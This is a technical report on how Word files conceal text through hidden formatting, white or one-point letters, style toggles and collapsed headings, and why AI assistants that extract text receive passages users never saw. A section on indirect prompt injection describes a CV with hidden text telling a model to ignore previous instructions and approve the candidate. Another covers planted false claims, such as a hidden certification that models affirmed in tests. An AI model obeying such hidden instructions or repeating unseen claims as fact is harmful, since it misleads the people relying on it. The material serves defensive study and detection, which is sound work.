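# Hidden, white and tiny text in Word files read by AI assistants

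## What does a Word file contain, and why do a person and an AI assistant read it differently?

A Microsoft Word file can contain text that a person reading it doesn't see. An author can mark a passage as hidden, colour it white on a white page, shrink it to one point (letters less than half a millimetre high), or collapse it under a heading. All of these methods leave the words in the file. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually receive the words of a Word file without most of its formatting, so they get these passages as ordinary sentences, alongside the ones the person saw.

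Among American workers who use AI chatbots on the job, 40% have used one to summarise information from documents, according to survey figures cited in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026). A person who skims a contract in Word and then asks an assistant about it may get answers based on sentences that nobody in the office has read.

Suppose a supplier sends a customer a Word file with one heading and these five sentences:

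| | Sentence | Formatting | What the customer sees in Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Delivery takes 30 days. | plain | the sentence |
| B | Delivery takes 60 days. | marked as hidden | nothing |
| C | The supplier is certified. | white on a white page | blank paper |
| D | The price excludes tax. | one point | at most a faint line |
| E | The contract ends in May. | plain, under a collapsed heading | the heading only |

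The customer learns that delivery takes 30 days. A typical extractor (software that reads the file's text without laying out pages) returns all five sentences in order, and nothing in its output distinguishes B, C, D or E from A.

Only B is what Word calls "hidden text." Word draws C and D on the page, but readers can't perceive them, so software has to look for them differently from B. E is ordinary text that one click on the heading would reveal. The umbrella term for all four is "unseen text."

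### Inside the .docx package

A .docx file follows a standard called Office Open XML, or OOXML, which has been Word's default format since Office 2007. It is a ZIP archive, the same kind of container people use to bundle files for email. Ecma International's *Office Open XML Overview* (2008), from the body that first published the standard, gives a quick way to check: on Windows, add ".zip" to the file's name and double-click. Inside are files called parts, most of them in XML, a text format that labels each piece of content with tags in angle brackets. Cut down to what matters here, the supplier's file looks like this:

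```
contract.docx
  [Content_Types].xml     the type of every part
  _rels/.rels             which part is the main document
  word/document.xml       the body text
  word/styles.xml         the styles: Normal, Heading 1 and so on
  word/settings.xml       document settings
```

A real file has more parts. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the contents of one that also has parts for the colour theme, the list numbering and the table of fonts. Comments, footnotes, headers and footers are each stored in separate parts, which some extractors read and others skip. All five sample sentences are in the body text.

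Word names the main part word/document.xml only by convention. Apache OpenOffice Wiki's *OOXML/WordProcessingML* warns programmers not to rely on that name, because the relationships file determines which part is the main document. Ecma International's smallest valid example, which contains only the text "Hello, world.", has three parts, and the main one is named document.xml and isn't in a folder.

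Within the main part, text sits in a short hierarchy. The document has a body, the body has paragraphs, a paragraph has runs, and a run has text. Sentence A, with nothing special about it, looks like this:

```xml
<w:p>
  <w:r>
    <w:t>Delivery takes 30 days.</w:t>
  </w:r>
</w:p>
```

The tag `w:p` opens a paragraph, `w:r` a run and `w:t` the text itself. The "w" is a prefix for the word-processing vocabulary of OOXML. A run is a stretch of text in which every character has the same formatting, and it cannot contain a smaller formatted stretch. If the supplier put only the number 30 in bold, Word would need three runs, one each for "Delivery takes ", "30" and " days." HTML, the language of web pages, lets one formatted stretch sit inside another.

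Formatting goes in a separate element of the run, `w:rPr`, short for run properties. Here is sentence A in italics:

```xml
<w:r>
  <w:rPr>
    <w:i/>
  </w:rPr>
  <w:t>Delivery takes 30 days.</w:t>
</w:r>
```

According to the standard's text, reproduced in docx4java's *Run*, `w:rPr` must come first in a run, and its contents apply to everything after it in that run. The line `<w:i/>` makes the run italic. Replacing that line with `<w:vanish/>` and changing 30 to 60 produces sentence B. White colour and one-point size are also set inside `w:rPr`.

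So the characters are in one element and their formatting is in another. A program can collect every `w:t` in the document, skip every `w:rPr`, and produce fluent, complete text in the correct order. This takes very little code and is what a programmer wants for most purposes, but it discards the only local sign that Word would not have shown sentence B.

The Python library python-docx, which many other tools build on, makes it easy to read text without its formatting. Each run has a property called `text`, which joins the characters of the run's `w:t` elements and turns tabs and line breaks into the matching characters. Font name, size and other formatting are in a separate property, `font`. A script that reads only `text` gets "Delivery takes 60 days." with no sign that its formatting is unusual.

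Word files store hidden text differently from tracked deletions. The standard's definition of `w:t`, as given in Microsoft's *Text Class*, says that the element holds literal text for display and excludes text that an author has deleted with change tracking on. A program that gathers `w:t` therefore leaves out deleted text without checking anything. Hidden text stays in `w:t`, and only a neighbouring property changes what Word does with it.

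Reading the run's own properties would not be enough either. Word applies the document's defaults first, then table, numbering, paragraph and character styles, and finally any direct formatting on the run. The result is the run's effective formatting. Many of these rules are in the styles part, so if the supplier had made C white through a style, the run itself might contain no colour. For properties such as bold, python-docx returns `None` when a run doesn't set them, and the programmer then has to work through the styles to find the value.

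The Word format is designed so that a program can do useful work on a small subset of a document. Ecma International lists this among the format's merits and gives the example of a batch tool that only updates copyright notices. A conforming program need not implement everything in the standard, which runs to more than 5,000 pages. The same flexibility lets a developer write an extractor that ignores whether text is white.

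### What Word does with the file, and what an AI application does

Word does far more work than an extractor before the customer sees anything. It combines the defaults, styles and direct formatting to determine how each run should look, leaves out anything formatted as hidden, breaks the text into lines and pages, and draws the result. The finished pages are not in the file. The standard specifies settings such as margins, fonts and justification, but developers can write their own methods for flowing text within them, so Word and a rival such as LibreOffice can lay out the same file differently. Ecma International contrasts this with PDF, which delivers a visual facsimile of a finished document.

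What the customer sees also depends on Word's settings. Word has a switch that forces hidden text to appear, which the standard allows, according to Microsoft's *Remove hidden text from a word processing document*. For a fair comparison, this report uses a fixed reference called the default view, which is what Word shows in print layout with hidden text and formatting marks switched off. This is roughly how most people read a document someone has sent them.

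Li writes *E(f)* for the text that an application extracts from a file *f*, and *H<sub>R</sub>(f)* for what a person sees when the program *R* shows the file in its default view. Any difference between the two is an extraction divergence. For the supplier's file, Word's default view shows the heading and sentence A, but the extracted text contains the heading and all five sentences, so the divergence is sentences B to E. The subscript *R* is included because different programs can display the same file differently.

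An AI application could avoid much of the problem by rendering the document as images, which show the pages as a person sees them, and giving those to a model that can read pictures. For Word files, the large developers mostly describe giving the model only the text. OpenAI's *File inputs*, the documentation for programmers who send files to its models, says that the service takes only text from a .docx file but sends the model both the text and an image of each page of a PDF. Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude* tells users that Claude gets only the text of documents other than PDFs. Google's *Document understanding* says that Gemini treats such documents as "normal text" and that charts and formatting are lost. An assistant may therefore receive rather different content from the same contract depending on whether a customer uploads it as a .docx file or a PDF.

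Coding agents are sometimes an exception, because they write and run their own scripts and can unpack the archive and inspect the XML. Li found that this often let them notice what a plain extraction would have missed. The extraction software in chat assistants is mostly undocumented, so readers can learn from the vendors' pages that the model receives text, but not which text.

The main reason to extract text is that it is faster and cheaper than having a model read images of the pages. Li timed markitdown, a popular Microsoft tool that converts Office files to a light text format called Markdown, at 63 milliseconds per document. Rendering documents and having a model read the images took about 12 seconds, or about 190 times as long. This overstates the difference somewhat, because Li's setup rendered each document with two different programs and had the model read both versions. Even half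 that time would be nearly 100 times as long as extraction. Each extra page also adds another image, and images use up tokens, the units in which developers charge for a model's input. Extracted text is also easy to split into passages and index for search.

Accuracy is a second reason for developers to use stored text, even when they can afford page images. In *Found but Not Read*, Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models page images containing the answer to a question, first alone and then with the page's text. Text extracted from the image by character-recognition software raised accuracy by 13 to 16 percentage points. An exact text layer, meaning the machine-readable characters stored with a page, roughly doubled that gain. The effect held across six models from three families, though for charts and figures the added text made no difference or lowered accuracy. The most accurate setup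 in that experiment therefore used stored characters, which can include text a person can't see. Li found that a run of half-point text, far too small to read, got past a checker that used a PDF's text layer instead of the page image.

Page images are therefore unlikely to replace extraction soon, and where developers do add them, the extracted text will often still be there.

### A false statement and an instruction

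Unseen text can mislead an assistant in two ways. The better known is prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the material it reads as instructions from its user. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system and only wrote something that ended up in it.

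The weakness arises because a language model receives the user's request and the document as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can train the model to give priority to the user's request, or mark off the document so that the boundary is easier to recognise. David C accepts that such measures make an attack harder, but doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the weakness, since the model still has no built-in distinction.

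The second harm doesn't require a command. Sentence C is a claim that the supplier is certified. If the customer asks the assistant whether the supplier is certified and it says yes, it has done what the customer asked with the material it had. Li tested this case in isolation, using a report whose hidden text claimed a security certification. Three current models each affirmed the certification in all ten trials when given the text from markitdown, and never did when given a clean version of the report.

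An injected instruction works only if the model complies, and better training can teach a model to refuse it, ignore it or warn the user. That training does little against a false statement such as "The supplier is certified," which contains no command for the model to refuse or for a filter to detect.

A false statement may still fail for other reasons. Sentence B contradicts A, so an assistant that receives both might well report the conflict, and the customer would then go back to the file. Sentence C contradicts nothing, so it is probably more dangerous than B. Li expects the greatest risk where one person inspects the document and another acts on the assistant's answer, because neither of them then compares the page with the answer.

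Sentences D and E, however, may be true. A customer would want to know that the price excludes tax and that the contract ends in May, and collapsing a heading is an ordinary way to tidy a long document. An assistant that mentions either fact has read more of the file than the customer did.

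## How does a Word file mark text as hidden?

The customer doesn't see sentence B because of one element in its run properties:

```xml
<w:r>
  <w:rPr>
    <w:vanish/>
  </w:rPr>
  <w:t>Delivery takes 60 days.</w:t>
</w:r>
```

The supplier hides the sentence by selecting it, opening Word's Font dialog and ticking "Hidden", as Microsoft's help page describes. In the standard's definition, which Microsoft's *Vanish Class* reproduces, w:vanish specifies whether a run's contents "shall be hidden from display at display time."

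That definition covers only display. It doesn't require software to encrypt the words, delete them before the supplier sends the file, or keep them from other programs, so an extractor that returns sentence B doesn't break the format's rules. A reader can also see the words on screen by turning on Word's option to show hidden text.

The element can also carry a value. According to docx4java's *vanish (Hidden Text)*, which reproduces the first edition of the standard, "on", "1" and "true" turn the property on, and "off", "0" and "false" turn it off. `<w:vanish/>` with no value also turns it on. A program that only searches the XML for "vanish" would therefore mistake text marked `<w:vanish w:val="0"/>` for hidden text. If the element is missing, the run takes the setting from its styles. If nothing sets the property at any level, the text is visible.

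### When styles hide text

An author can also put w:vanish in a style. This is convenient in a long document, because changing the style hides or reveals every passage that uses it. The passages themselves then contain no w:vanish, so a program has to work out their effective formatting to know whether Word will show them.

With colour or size, a more specific setting replaces a more general one. Hidden text works differently because w:vanish is one of twelve toggle properties, which also include bold, italics and small capitals. A style that turns a toggle property on reverses the state produced by the earlier levels, while a style that sets it to "off" changes nothing. Direct formatting sets the property to on or off regardless of the styles.

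The rule makes sense for bold. *Assembling Paragraph and Run Properties for Cells in an Open XML WordprocessingML*, a Microsoft blog post by White about turning Word files into web pages, gives the example of a table style that makes a cell bold. If the paragraph style in that cell also sets bold, its designer presumably wanted the text to stand out, which in a bold cell means making it lighter. The rule has an odd effect on hidden text, because a sentence that two styles each hide becomes visible again.

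The document defaults are an exception. They normally give way to any later conflicting setting, as docx4java's *docDefaults (Document Default Paragraph and Run Properties)* explains. But styles can't reverse a toggle property that the defaults turn on; only direct formatting can. White reproduces this by applying the defaults' toggle properties a second time, after the styles. The whole calculation fits in two lines:

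```
if the run sets w:vanish directly:   hidden = X
otherwise:                           hidden = D or (T xor P xor C)
```

Here X is the run's own setting, D is the setting in the document defaults, and T, P and C are the settings in the table, paragraph and character styles. The part in brackets is true when one or all three styles turn the property on, and false when none or two do.

Suppose the supplier's file has a paragraph style named Internal and a character style named Draft, and both contain `<w:vanish/>`. Sentence B could then appear in the main part in any of these four versions:

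```xml
<!-- 1. One style turns it on -->
<w:p>
  <w:pPr><w:pStyle w:val="Internal"/></w:pPr>
  <w:r><w:t>Delivery takes 60 days.</w:t></w:r>
</w:p>

<!-- 2. Two styles turn it on -->
<w:p>
  <w:pPr><w:pStyle w:val="Internal"/></w:pPr>
  <w:r>
    <w:rPr><w:rStyle w:val="Draft"/></w:rPr>
    <w:t>Delivery takes 60 days.</w:t>
  </w:r>
</w:p>

<!-- 3. Direct formatting turns it on -->
<w:p>
  <w:r>
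    <w:rPr><w:vanish/></w:rPr>
    <w:t>Delivery takes 60 days.</w:t>
  </w:r>
</w:p>

<!-- 4. One style turns it on, direct formatting turns it off -->
<w:p>
  <w:pPr><w:pStyle w:val="Internal"/></w:pPr>
  <w:r>
    <w:rPr><w:vanish w:val="0"/></w:rPr>
    <w:t>Delivery takes 60 days.</w:t>
  </w:r>
</w:p>
```

In version 1, the paragraph style hides the sentence. In version 2, the character style reverses the paragraph style, so the customer reads that delivery takes 60 days. Version 3 is the original sentence B, which is hidden regardless of the styles. In version 4, the direct setting overrides the paragraph style, so the sentence is visible.

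Versions 3 and 4 both have w:vanish next to the text, but the text is hidden in only one of them. It is also hidden in one of versions 1 and 2, which don't have the element there. A program that looks for the element in the main part, without reading its value or the styles, would be right in two of the four cases.

### Where programs apply the rule differently

Word departs from the standard, under which a paragraph style toggles whatever state came before it. According to Microsoft's *2.1.258 Part 1 Section 17.7.8, Paragraph Styles*, Word instead resets the property to the value in the paragraph style, if the style has one. The difference matters when the text is in a table whose style also sets w:vanish.

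WordPad, the simple editor that Microsoft long included with Windows, is different again. It supports w:vanish but doesn't treat it as a toggle, according to Microsoft's *2.1.90 Part 4 Section, vanish (Hidden Text)*. If two styles turn the property on, it should simply stay on. All three sets of rules agree on versions 1, 3 and 4 above, but they give different results for these combinations:

| Settings for w:vanish | Standard | Word | WordPad |
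|---|---|---|---|
| On in the paragraph style and the character style (version 2) | visible | visible | hidden |
| On in the table style and the paragraph style | visible | hidden | hidden |
| On in the table style, off in the paragraph style | hidden | visible | visible |

With version 2, a customer who opens the contract in Word would see the 60-day sentence, but a colleague who opens it in WordPad would not. The second row is more awkward for anyone writing a checker, because a program that followed the published standard exactly would report the sentence as visible, while Word would hide it. Since the customer opens the file in Word, a checker has to match Word's behaviour.

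Other developers have had trouble with toggle properties too. A bug report for LibreOffice, a free office suite, describes a file in which Word showed one or two words of a paragraph in bold while LibreOffice showed the whole paragraph in bold. A tester found the same fault in versions as old as 3.5. A change in December 2023 fixed it by adding support for toggle properties when LibreOffice opens and saves Word files. *OpenXML Filter*, a bug report about translation software, describes a run whose bold setting changed from false to true after processing. The reporter suspected that the tool took the last value it found in the styles. Both reports concern bold, but if a program made the second mistake with w:vanish, version 4 would be visible before processing and hidden afterward.

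The rule is hard to interpret. In the first edition, a style toggles the state "as specified up to this point in the hierarchy", but a style can itself inherit from another style of the same kind. docstest's *Font*, a copy of design notes for the python-docx library, assumes that toggling also happens between a character style and the style it inherits from, though the explanation includes an "(I think)". White first merges each chain of inherited styles, then toggles between the table, paragraph and character results. The two readings can give opposite answers for the same sentence. python-docx leaves the styles to the programmer, so the `None` it returns for sentence B in version 1 doesn't settle whether Word shows the sentence.

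### Hidden paragraph marks and run-in headings

Every paragraph in Word ends with a paragraph mark, which Word displays as ¶ when a user switches on formatting marks. The mark has run properties too, so an author can hide it. The next paragraph then continues on the same line.

An ordinary w:vanish on the paragraph mark has this effect only while hidden text is not displayed. A second OOXML element, w:specVanish, makes a paragraph mark always behave as if hidden, even when the reader displays hidden text, according to the standard's text as reproduced in Microsoft's *SpecVanish Class*. The element applies only to paragraph marks, and software can ignore it on any other run. According to docstest's notes, it isn't a toggle property.

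Its main use is the run-in heading, a heading that shares a line with the text it introduces. Word applies a heading style to a whole paragraph, and a table of contents picks up everything in that paragraph. Without w:specVanish, an author who wanted only the first word in the table of contents would have to put that word on its own line. With it, the supplier could write:

```xml
<w:p>
  <w:pPr>
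    <w:pStyle w:val="Heading2"/>
    <w:rPr>
      <w:specVanish/>
    </w:rPr>
  </w:pPr>
  <w:r><w:t>Terms.</w:t></w:r>
</w:p>
<w:p>
  <w:r>
    <w:t xml:space="preserve"> Delivery takes 30 days.</w:t>
  </w:r>
</w:p>
```

The customer sees one line:

> **Terms.** Delivery takes 30 days.

The table of contents lists only "Terms." The attribute `xml:space="preserve"` keeps the space in front of "Delivery".

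Word calls this kind of mark a style separator. Microsoft's *Selection.InsertStyleSeparator method (Word)* describes it as a special hidden paragraph mark that joins paragraphs with different styles, and warns that inserting one changes the document's paragraph count because two paragraphs become one. The XML still contains two `w:p` elements, so an extractor that starts a new line for each one will split text that Word shows as one line.

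Style separators have been in Word since Word 2002, according to Office Watch's *Choose the words to show in a Word Table of Contents*. Users insert one with Ctrl+Alt+Enter, and many seem to find it by accident. In *CTRL+ALT+Enter function in Word 2010* (2014), a Microsoft forum thread, a user who had been using the separator for some time to keep equations out of cross-references asked what the pilcrow (¶) in a dotted box was for. Suzanne Barnhill, a volunteer moderator, replied that it is most commonly used for run-in headings. She added that it can also separate a caption from the source note that follows, so that only the caption appears in the table of figures. Word shows the dotted-box symbol when formatting marks are on, but the text before and after the separator stays on the same line.

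Lawyers rely on style separators. A user who reported a LibreOffice bug gave the example of a contract's list of definitions, in which each defined term is a heading followed by its meaning on the same line. LibreOffice 6.4 split three such definitions across six lines. The user, who translates patents and other documents for US federal courts, learned of style separators from the instructions of a judge's clerk, who wanted only the essential part of each heading in the navigation pane. In LibreOffice's *Writer subtitle style being put into a frame*, another user asked how to turn off inline headings, which LibreOffice added support for in version 25.2, according to a reply. WordPad doesn't support w:specVanish, according to Microsoft's *2.1.85 Part 4 Section 2.3.2.34, specVanish*.

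In a run-in heading, Word hides only the break between two paragraphs, and the words stay visible. A filter that treated w:specVanish like w:vanish and deleted the paragraph would remove a heading that the customer can see. In a contract, that heading might be the term that the rest of the line defines.

In January 2026 Stefan Blom, a volunteer on Microsoft's support forum, confirmed that adding a style separator after a numbered heading in Word 2512 made the number disappear from the page. The number was still in the formatting and appeared in the table of contents. Sanjeev K (2026), in *style separator causes heading number to disappear*, reported that hiding the paragraph mark by hand had the same effect. By March another volunteer, Charles Kenyon, had replied that release 2602 fixed the fault. During those weeks, someone reading a contract in an affected version could have seen a clause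 with a number in the table of contents but none on the page, even though nobody had tried to conceal anything.

### Web view, table rows and style names

Three other elements have "hidden" in their names, and none of them does quite what w:vanish does.

The first, w:webHidden, hides a run only when an application shows the document as a web page. It shouldn't affect the normal paginated view, according to docx4java's *webHidden (Web Hidden Text)*. If sentence B had w:webHidden instead of w:vanish, a customer would see it in print layout, the default view, but not after switching to Word's web layout.

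A table row can contain w:hidden in its row properties:

```xml
<w:tr>
  <w:trPr>
    <w:hidden/>
  </w:trPr>
</w:tr>
```

The w:hidden element hides the mark at the end of a table row. Word displays the whole row if any part of it is visible, and the end mark counts as a part. If an author hides the text in every cell but not the end mark, an empty row stays on the page. In the example in docx4java's *hidden (Hidden Table Row Marker)*, the row doesn't appear on screen or in print, but it has no cells. According to the standard's explanation, unhidden text in a cell should keep the row visible. Anyone checking a table therefore has to look at both w:hidden and the w:vanish state of the text. As with w:vanish, an application can have a setting that displays the hidden row anyway.

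Inside a style definition, the same tag, w:hidden, only keeps the style's name out of menus. docx4java's *hidden (Hide Style From User Interface)* states that text in that style keeps its normal formatting. A program that searches a file for w:hidden needs to check which element the tag is in, because elsewhere it may indicate a hidden table row.

### What Word displays, prints and returns

A customer can reveal sentence B in two ways. The Show/Hide ¶ button on the Home tab displays all formatting marks, including hidden text. The "Hidden text" checkbox under File > Options > Display keeps hidden text visible even when the button is off. Microsoft's *Word Options (Display)* describes a dotted line under the revealed text. On a Mac, the checkbox is in Word's preferences, under View.

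So a customer who usually works with formatting marks on could notice sentence B without looking for it. But the setting may not carry over from one file to the next. According to Microsoft, the options for showing formatting marks in Word 2003 and Word 2007 applied to each document separately, so showing hidden text in one open file left it off in another.

By default, Word doesn't print hidden text, even when it is showing on screen, because Word controls printing and display separately, as WordTips' *Printing Hidden Text* explains. A "Print hidden text" checkbox in the same options changes this for every document the user prints, according to Office Watch's *Hidden Text Printing options and workaround for Word*, which criticizes Word for leaving the setting out of the print dialog, where people would expect it.

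With display off and printing on, Word prints sentence B but doesn't show it on the screen. Word doesn't print the dotted line, so nothing on the page distinguishes "Delivery takes 60 days." from "Delivery takes 30 days." Someone who had ticked the printing box months earlier for another document might be surprised to find both delivery times in the printed contract.

Microsoft's help pages on hiding text and on display options cover the screen and the printer, but not what happens to hidden text when a user searches the document or copies a passage. The closest documented rule is for macros, the small programs that automate Word. According to Microsoft's *Font.Hidden property (Word)*, ShowHiddenText controls whether Word displays hidden text, and IncludeHiddenText controls whether the passages a macro retrieves include hidden text that isn't displayed.

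Even inside Word, then, "the text of the document" may or may not include hidden text. Whether a macro that reads the supplier's contract gets sentence B depends on a switch that its programmer may never have thought about. Word has already combined the styles when the macro runs, so the programmer shouldn't need to work through the toggle rules. An extractor that reads the XML has neither the switch nor the combined styles unless its developer has built them in. Converters that export Word files to PDF, HTML or plain text vary in this respect.

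A macro can check for hidden text with the same property, Font.Hidden. For a selection, it returns true if all of the text is hidden, false if none is, and wdUndefined if only some is. For sentences A and B together, it would return wdUndefined.

### Ordinary uses of hidden text

People have many reasons to hide text in Word other than deception. Help Desk Geek's *How to Hide Text and Show Hidden Text in Microsoft Word* suggests it for private editing notes and for alternate print versions of one document. For example, a teacher can type the answers under each question as hidden text, print the worksheet for the class, then tick "Print hidden text" and print the answer key. The teacher then has only one file to update.

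Sometimes an author wants text to appear on paper but not on screen. TechRepublic's *How to hide content on-screen in Word, but still print it* shows how to do this with the word "Confidential" in a page header. Word also formats some text as hidden automatically. When an author marks a term for the index, Word inserts a small code beside it and hides the code so that it doesn't interrupt the sentence.

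Sentence B could also be hidden for an ordinary reason. The supplier may quote 30 days to domestic customers and 60 to overseas ones, keep both sentences in one template, and hide whichever doesn't apply. The XML would be the same if the supplier had hidden the sentence to mislead someone, so a reader could guess the supplier's intent only from the wording and context.

These uses all depend on a person opening the file in Word. The teacher's worksheet works because Word's default view doesn't show students the answers. If a student uploads the file to an assistant whose extractor ignores w:vanish, the assistant receives each question followed by its answer.

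## What makes text invisible when it is not marked as hidden?

Sentences C, D and E contain no w:vanish, so Word's option for showing hidden text does not reveal them. Colour conceals C, size conceals D, and a collapsed heading conceals E.

After resolving the styles, a program can tell from w:vanish whether text is marked as hidden. It is harder to tell whether colour or size makes text invisible. White text may be a readable table heading on a dark background, and the format doesn't define a size below which people stop noticing text.

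### Where the white comes from

Sentence C is white because of a w:color element in its run properties:

```xml
<w:r>
  <w:rPr>
    <w:color w:val="FFFFFF"/>
  </w:rPr>
  <w:t>The supplier is certified.</w:t>
</w:r>
```

FFFFFF is three two-digit hexadecimal numbers, for red, green and blue. Each runs from 00 to FF (255), and all three at their maximum make white. An author can also pick a colour from the document's theme, a shared palette in a separate part of the file, or leave the choice to the software with the value "auto":

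```xml
<w:color w:val="FFFFFF"/>                        <!-- fixed -->
<w:color w:val="000000" w:themeColor="light1"/>  <!-- from the theme -->
<w:color w:val="auto"/>                          <!-- up to the software -->
```

Software ignores w:val when w:themeColor is present, according to the standard's text in Microsoft's *Color Class*. In Word's standard theme light1 is white, so the second line produces white text even though its w:val is the code for black. A program that read only w:val would report the text as black and legible. The supplier could also redefine one of the palette's accent colours as white. Every run with that accent colour would then be white, even though FFFFFF appeared in neither the runs nor the styles.

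A theme colour can have a shade, which darkens it, or a tint, which lightens it. The standard scales red, green and blue separately. Word instead converts the colour to hue, saturation and luminance and changes only the luminance, according to Microsoft's *2.1.72 Part 1 Section 17.3.2.6, color (Run Content Color)*. In the standard's example, an orange at half shade, the two methods give noticeably different browns (7B4B23 and roughly 984807). They give the same result for white, black and grey, so a checker that looks for white or pale grey text can mostly ignore the difference.

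The colour value "auto" usually keeps text visible, because the software picks a colour to suit the background. It also applies when nothing in the file sets a colour. In sample code from Aspose, which sells software libraries for handling Word files, automatic text is white on dark blue shading and black on light blue. Sentence A should therefore stay legible if the supplier put it in a dark box, but a sentence with its colour fixed as black might not.

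### What is behind the letters

Suppose the contract also has a table with a dark blue header row. One of the header cells looks like this:

```xml
<w:tc>
  <w:tcPr>
    <w:shd w:val="clear" w:color="auto" w:fill="1F3864"/>
  </w:tcPr>
  <w:p>
    <w:r>
      <w:rPr>
        <w:color w:val="FFFFFF"/>
      </w:rPr>
      <w:t>Delivery time</w:t>
    </w:r>
  </w:p>
</w:tc>
```

"Delivery time" has the same run properties as sentence C, but the customer can read it easily because its cell is dark. Header rows like this are common, and several of Word's built-in table styles produce them. A filter that deleted all white text would remove the column headings and leave the assistant with unlabelled numbers.

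To tell the two cases apart, a program has to find the colour behind the run. Word has several places to store one:

| Background | Where the file stores it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight | w:highlight in the run properties | the run |
| Run shading | w:shd in the run properties | the run |
| Paragraph shading | w:shd in the paragraph properties | the paragraph |
| Cell shading | w:shd in the cell properties | the table cell |
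| Page colour | w:background in the main part | every page |

The rows list the layers from top to bottom. A highlight covers run shading, run shading covers paragraph shading, and so on down to the page. A program can use the first background it finds in this order and assume white paper if it finds none. It also has to check the styles, because a built-in table style may set both the white text and the blue cell colour in the styles part, and neither colour would then appear near the words "Delivery time".

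Text of any colour is invisible when the colour behind it matches. Black text with a black highlight is as unreadable as white on white, and people who black out names this way before sharing a document leave the names in the file. White text with a white highlight would look like a blank strip, even inside the dark header cell.

Word shows page colour in print layout only if the settings part switches it on, and by default Word doesn't print it. White text on a dark green page can therefore be easy to read on the screen but invisible on the printout.

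Li describes a rule that removes text whose colour matches the page background and keeps white text on a coloured page. This is better than deleting all white text, but a checker that compared text only with the page would still remove a white header in a blue table cell on a white page.

The XML doesn't always show whether text is visible. An author can place a photograph behind the text, and no single colour value describes a photograph. Li accepts that whether a reader can see text coloured like a background image depends on how software renders the page.

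A run's colour may not be enough to tell whether its text is visible either. Since Word 2010, text can have a separate fill for effects such as gradients, and the colours in that fill can include an alpha value, which controls transparency, according to Microsoft's *SchemeColor Class*. Fully transparent letters should be invisible whatever w:color contains.

### How much contrast a reader needs

There is a standard measure for the contrast between two colours. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the technical standards of the web, uses it in its accessibility guidelines, known as WCAG. W3C's *Technique G18* gives the calculation, which converts each colour to a brightness and then compares the two:

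```
for each of red, green and blue:
    c = value / 255
    if c <= 0.04045:   c = c / 12.92
    otherwise:         c = ((c + 0.055) / 1.055) ^ 2.4

L = 0.2126 * red + 0.7152 * green + 0.0722 * blue

contrast = (L of lighter colour + 0.05) / (L of darker colour + 0.05)
```

L is the relative luminance, which is 0 for black and 1 for white. The colour FEFEFE is one step below white in red, green and blue. FE is 254, and 254 divided by 255 is 0.9961, which the second branch turns into 0.9911. The three values are equal and their weights add up to 1, so L is also 0.9911. Its contrast against white is 1.05 divided by 1.0411, or about 1.01.

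| Text colour | Background | L of the text | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFFFFF (white) | white | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| FEFEFE | white | 0.991 | 1.01 |
| D9D9D9 (pale grey) | white | 0.694 | 1.41 |
| 767676 (mid-grey) | white | 0.181 | 4.54 |
| 000000 (black) | white | 0.000 | 21.00 |
| FFFFFF (white) | 1F3864 (the table header) | 1.000 | 11.6 |

White appears in both the first and last rows, but its contrast is the lowest possible in one and high enough to read comfortably in the other. This is why the W3C procedure measures the background immediately next to the letter.

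W3C's guidelines set a minimum contrast ratio of 4.5 for text of ordinary size to be legible. Pale grey on white falls far short of that, but most people with normal sight would notice it and could probably read it. A checker for imperceptible text therefore needs a lower cut-off, somewhere between 1.01 and 1.41, and the guidelines don't supply one.

The formula also ignores hue. Pure yellow (FFFF00) on white has a contrast of only 1.07, which is closer to the contrast of FEFEFE than to that of pale grey. Yellow text on white is hard to read, but a customer would see that something yellow was there. A cut-off of 1.1 would catch FEFEFE but also flag yellow words the author wanted people to notice.

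FEFEFE is a useful test case because it gets past any program that searches for FFFFFF and can also mislead software that checks the page instead of the XML. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that looks for concealed prompts in PDFs and web pages by comparing their stored text with what character-recognition software can read. That software could read FEFEFE text on a white background, which people can't, so the tool blurs low-contrast areas first. Without the blurring, it could treat sentence C as visible if the supplier had used FEFEFE.

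### One-point letters

Sentence D has an ordinary colour and a very small size:

```xml
<w:r>
  <w:rPr>
    <w:sz w:val="2"/>
  </w:rPr>
  <w:t>The price excludes tax.</w:t>
</w:r>
```

The value is 2 because w:sz counts in half-points, according to Microsoft's *FontSize Class*. Ordinary 11-point text has a w:sz of 22. A programmer who assumed the unit was whole points would search for a value of 1 and miss sentence D.

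A point is 1/72 of an inch, or about 0.35 mm. In a one-point font, that height includes room for the tails of letters such as "p", so a capital T is only about a quarter of a millimetre tall. The whole sentence is roughly 4 mm long. Murray notes that text this small can look like a short straight line, which a reader easily overlooks. On a screen at normal size, one point is about 1.3 of the standard pixels that web pages use for measurement, which is too little space for a letter to keep its shape.

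The w:sz element sets the size of Latin letters and most other scripts, but Arabic and Hebrew text takes its size from a separate element, w:szCs. A one-point sentence in Arabic could therefore have a normal w:sz, and a checker that reads only w:sz would miss it. Tiny sizes also appear in innocent files. Word needs a paragraph after a table, and when a table fills the last page, that empty paragraph can spill over and create a blank page. A common fix is to shrink the paragraph to one point. It contains no text, so a checker should look at size only where a run contains characters.

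At 500% zoom, Word's maximum, sentence D looks like five-point type, which is small but readable on a good screen. Half-point text, the size Li tested, would look like 2.5-point type at that zoom, and the customer would probably have to select it and increase the font size to read it.

Zooming in does not make sentence C visible. The contrast formula does not include text size, so white on white stays at 1.00 however large the letters are. If the supplier had made one sentence both white and tiny, the customer still could not see it after enlarging it to fill the screen.

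The size at which text becomes too small to see depends on the screen, the printer and the reader's eyesight. A fixed size limit is still practical for a first check, because few people would set a sentence in one- or two-point type for others to read. Six-point text is much harder to judge, because many genuine contracts and forms use it for conditions that the customer is supposed to read.

### Lines squeezed together

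Black letters of normal size can become unreadable if the lines are too close together. A paragraph property, w:spacing, controls this:

```xml
<w:pPr>
  <w:spacing w:line="24" w:lineRule="auto"/>
</w:pPr>
```

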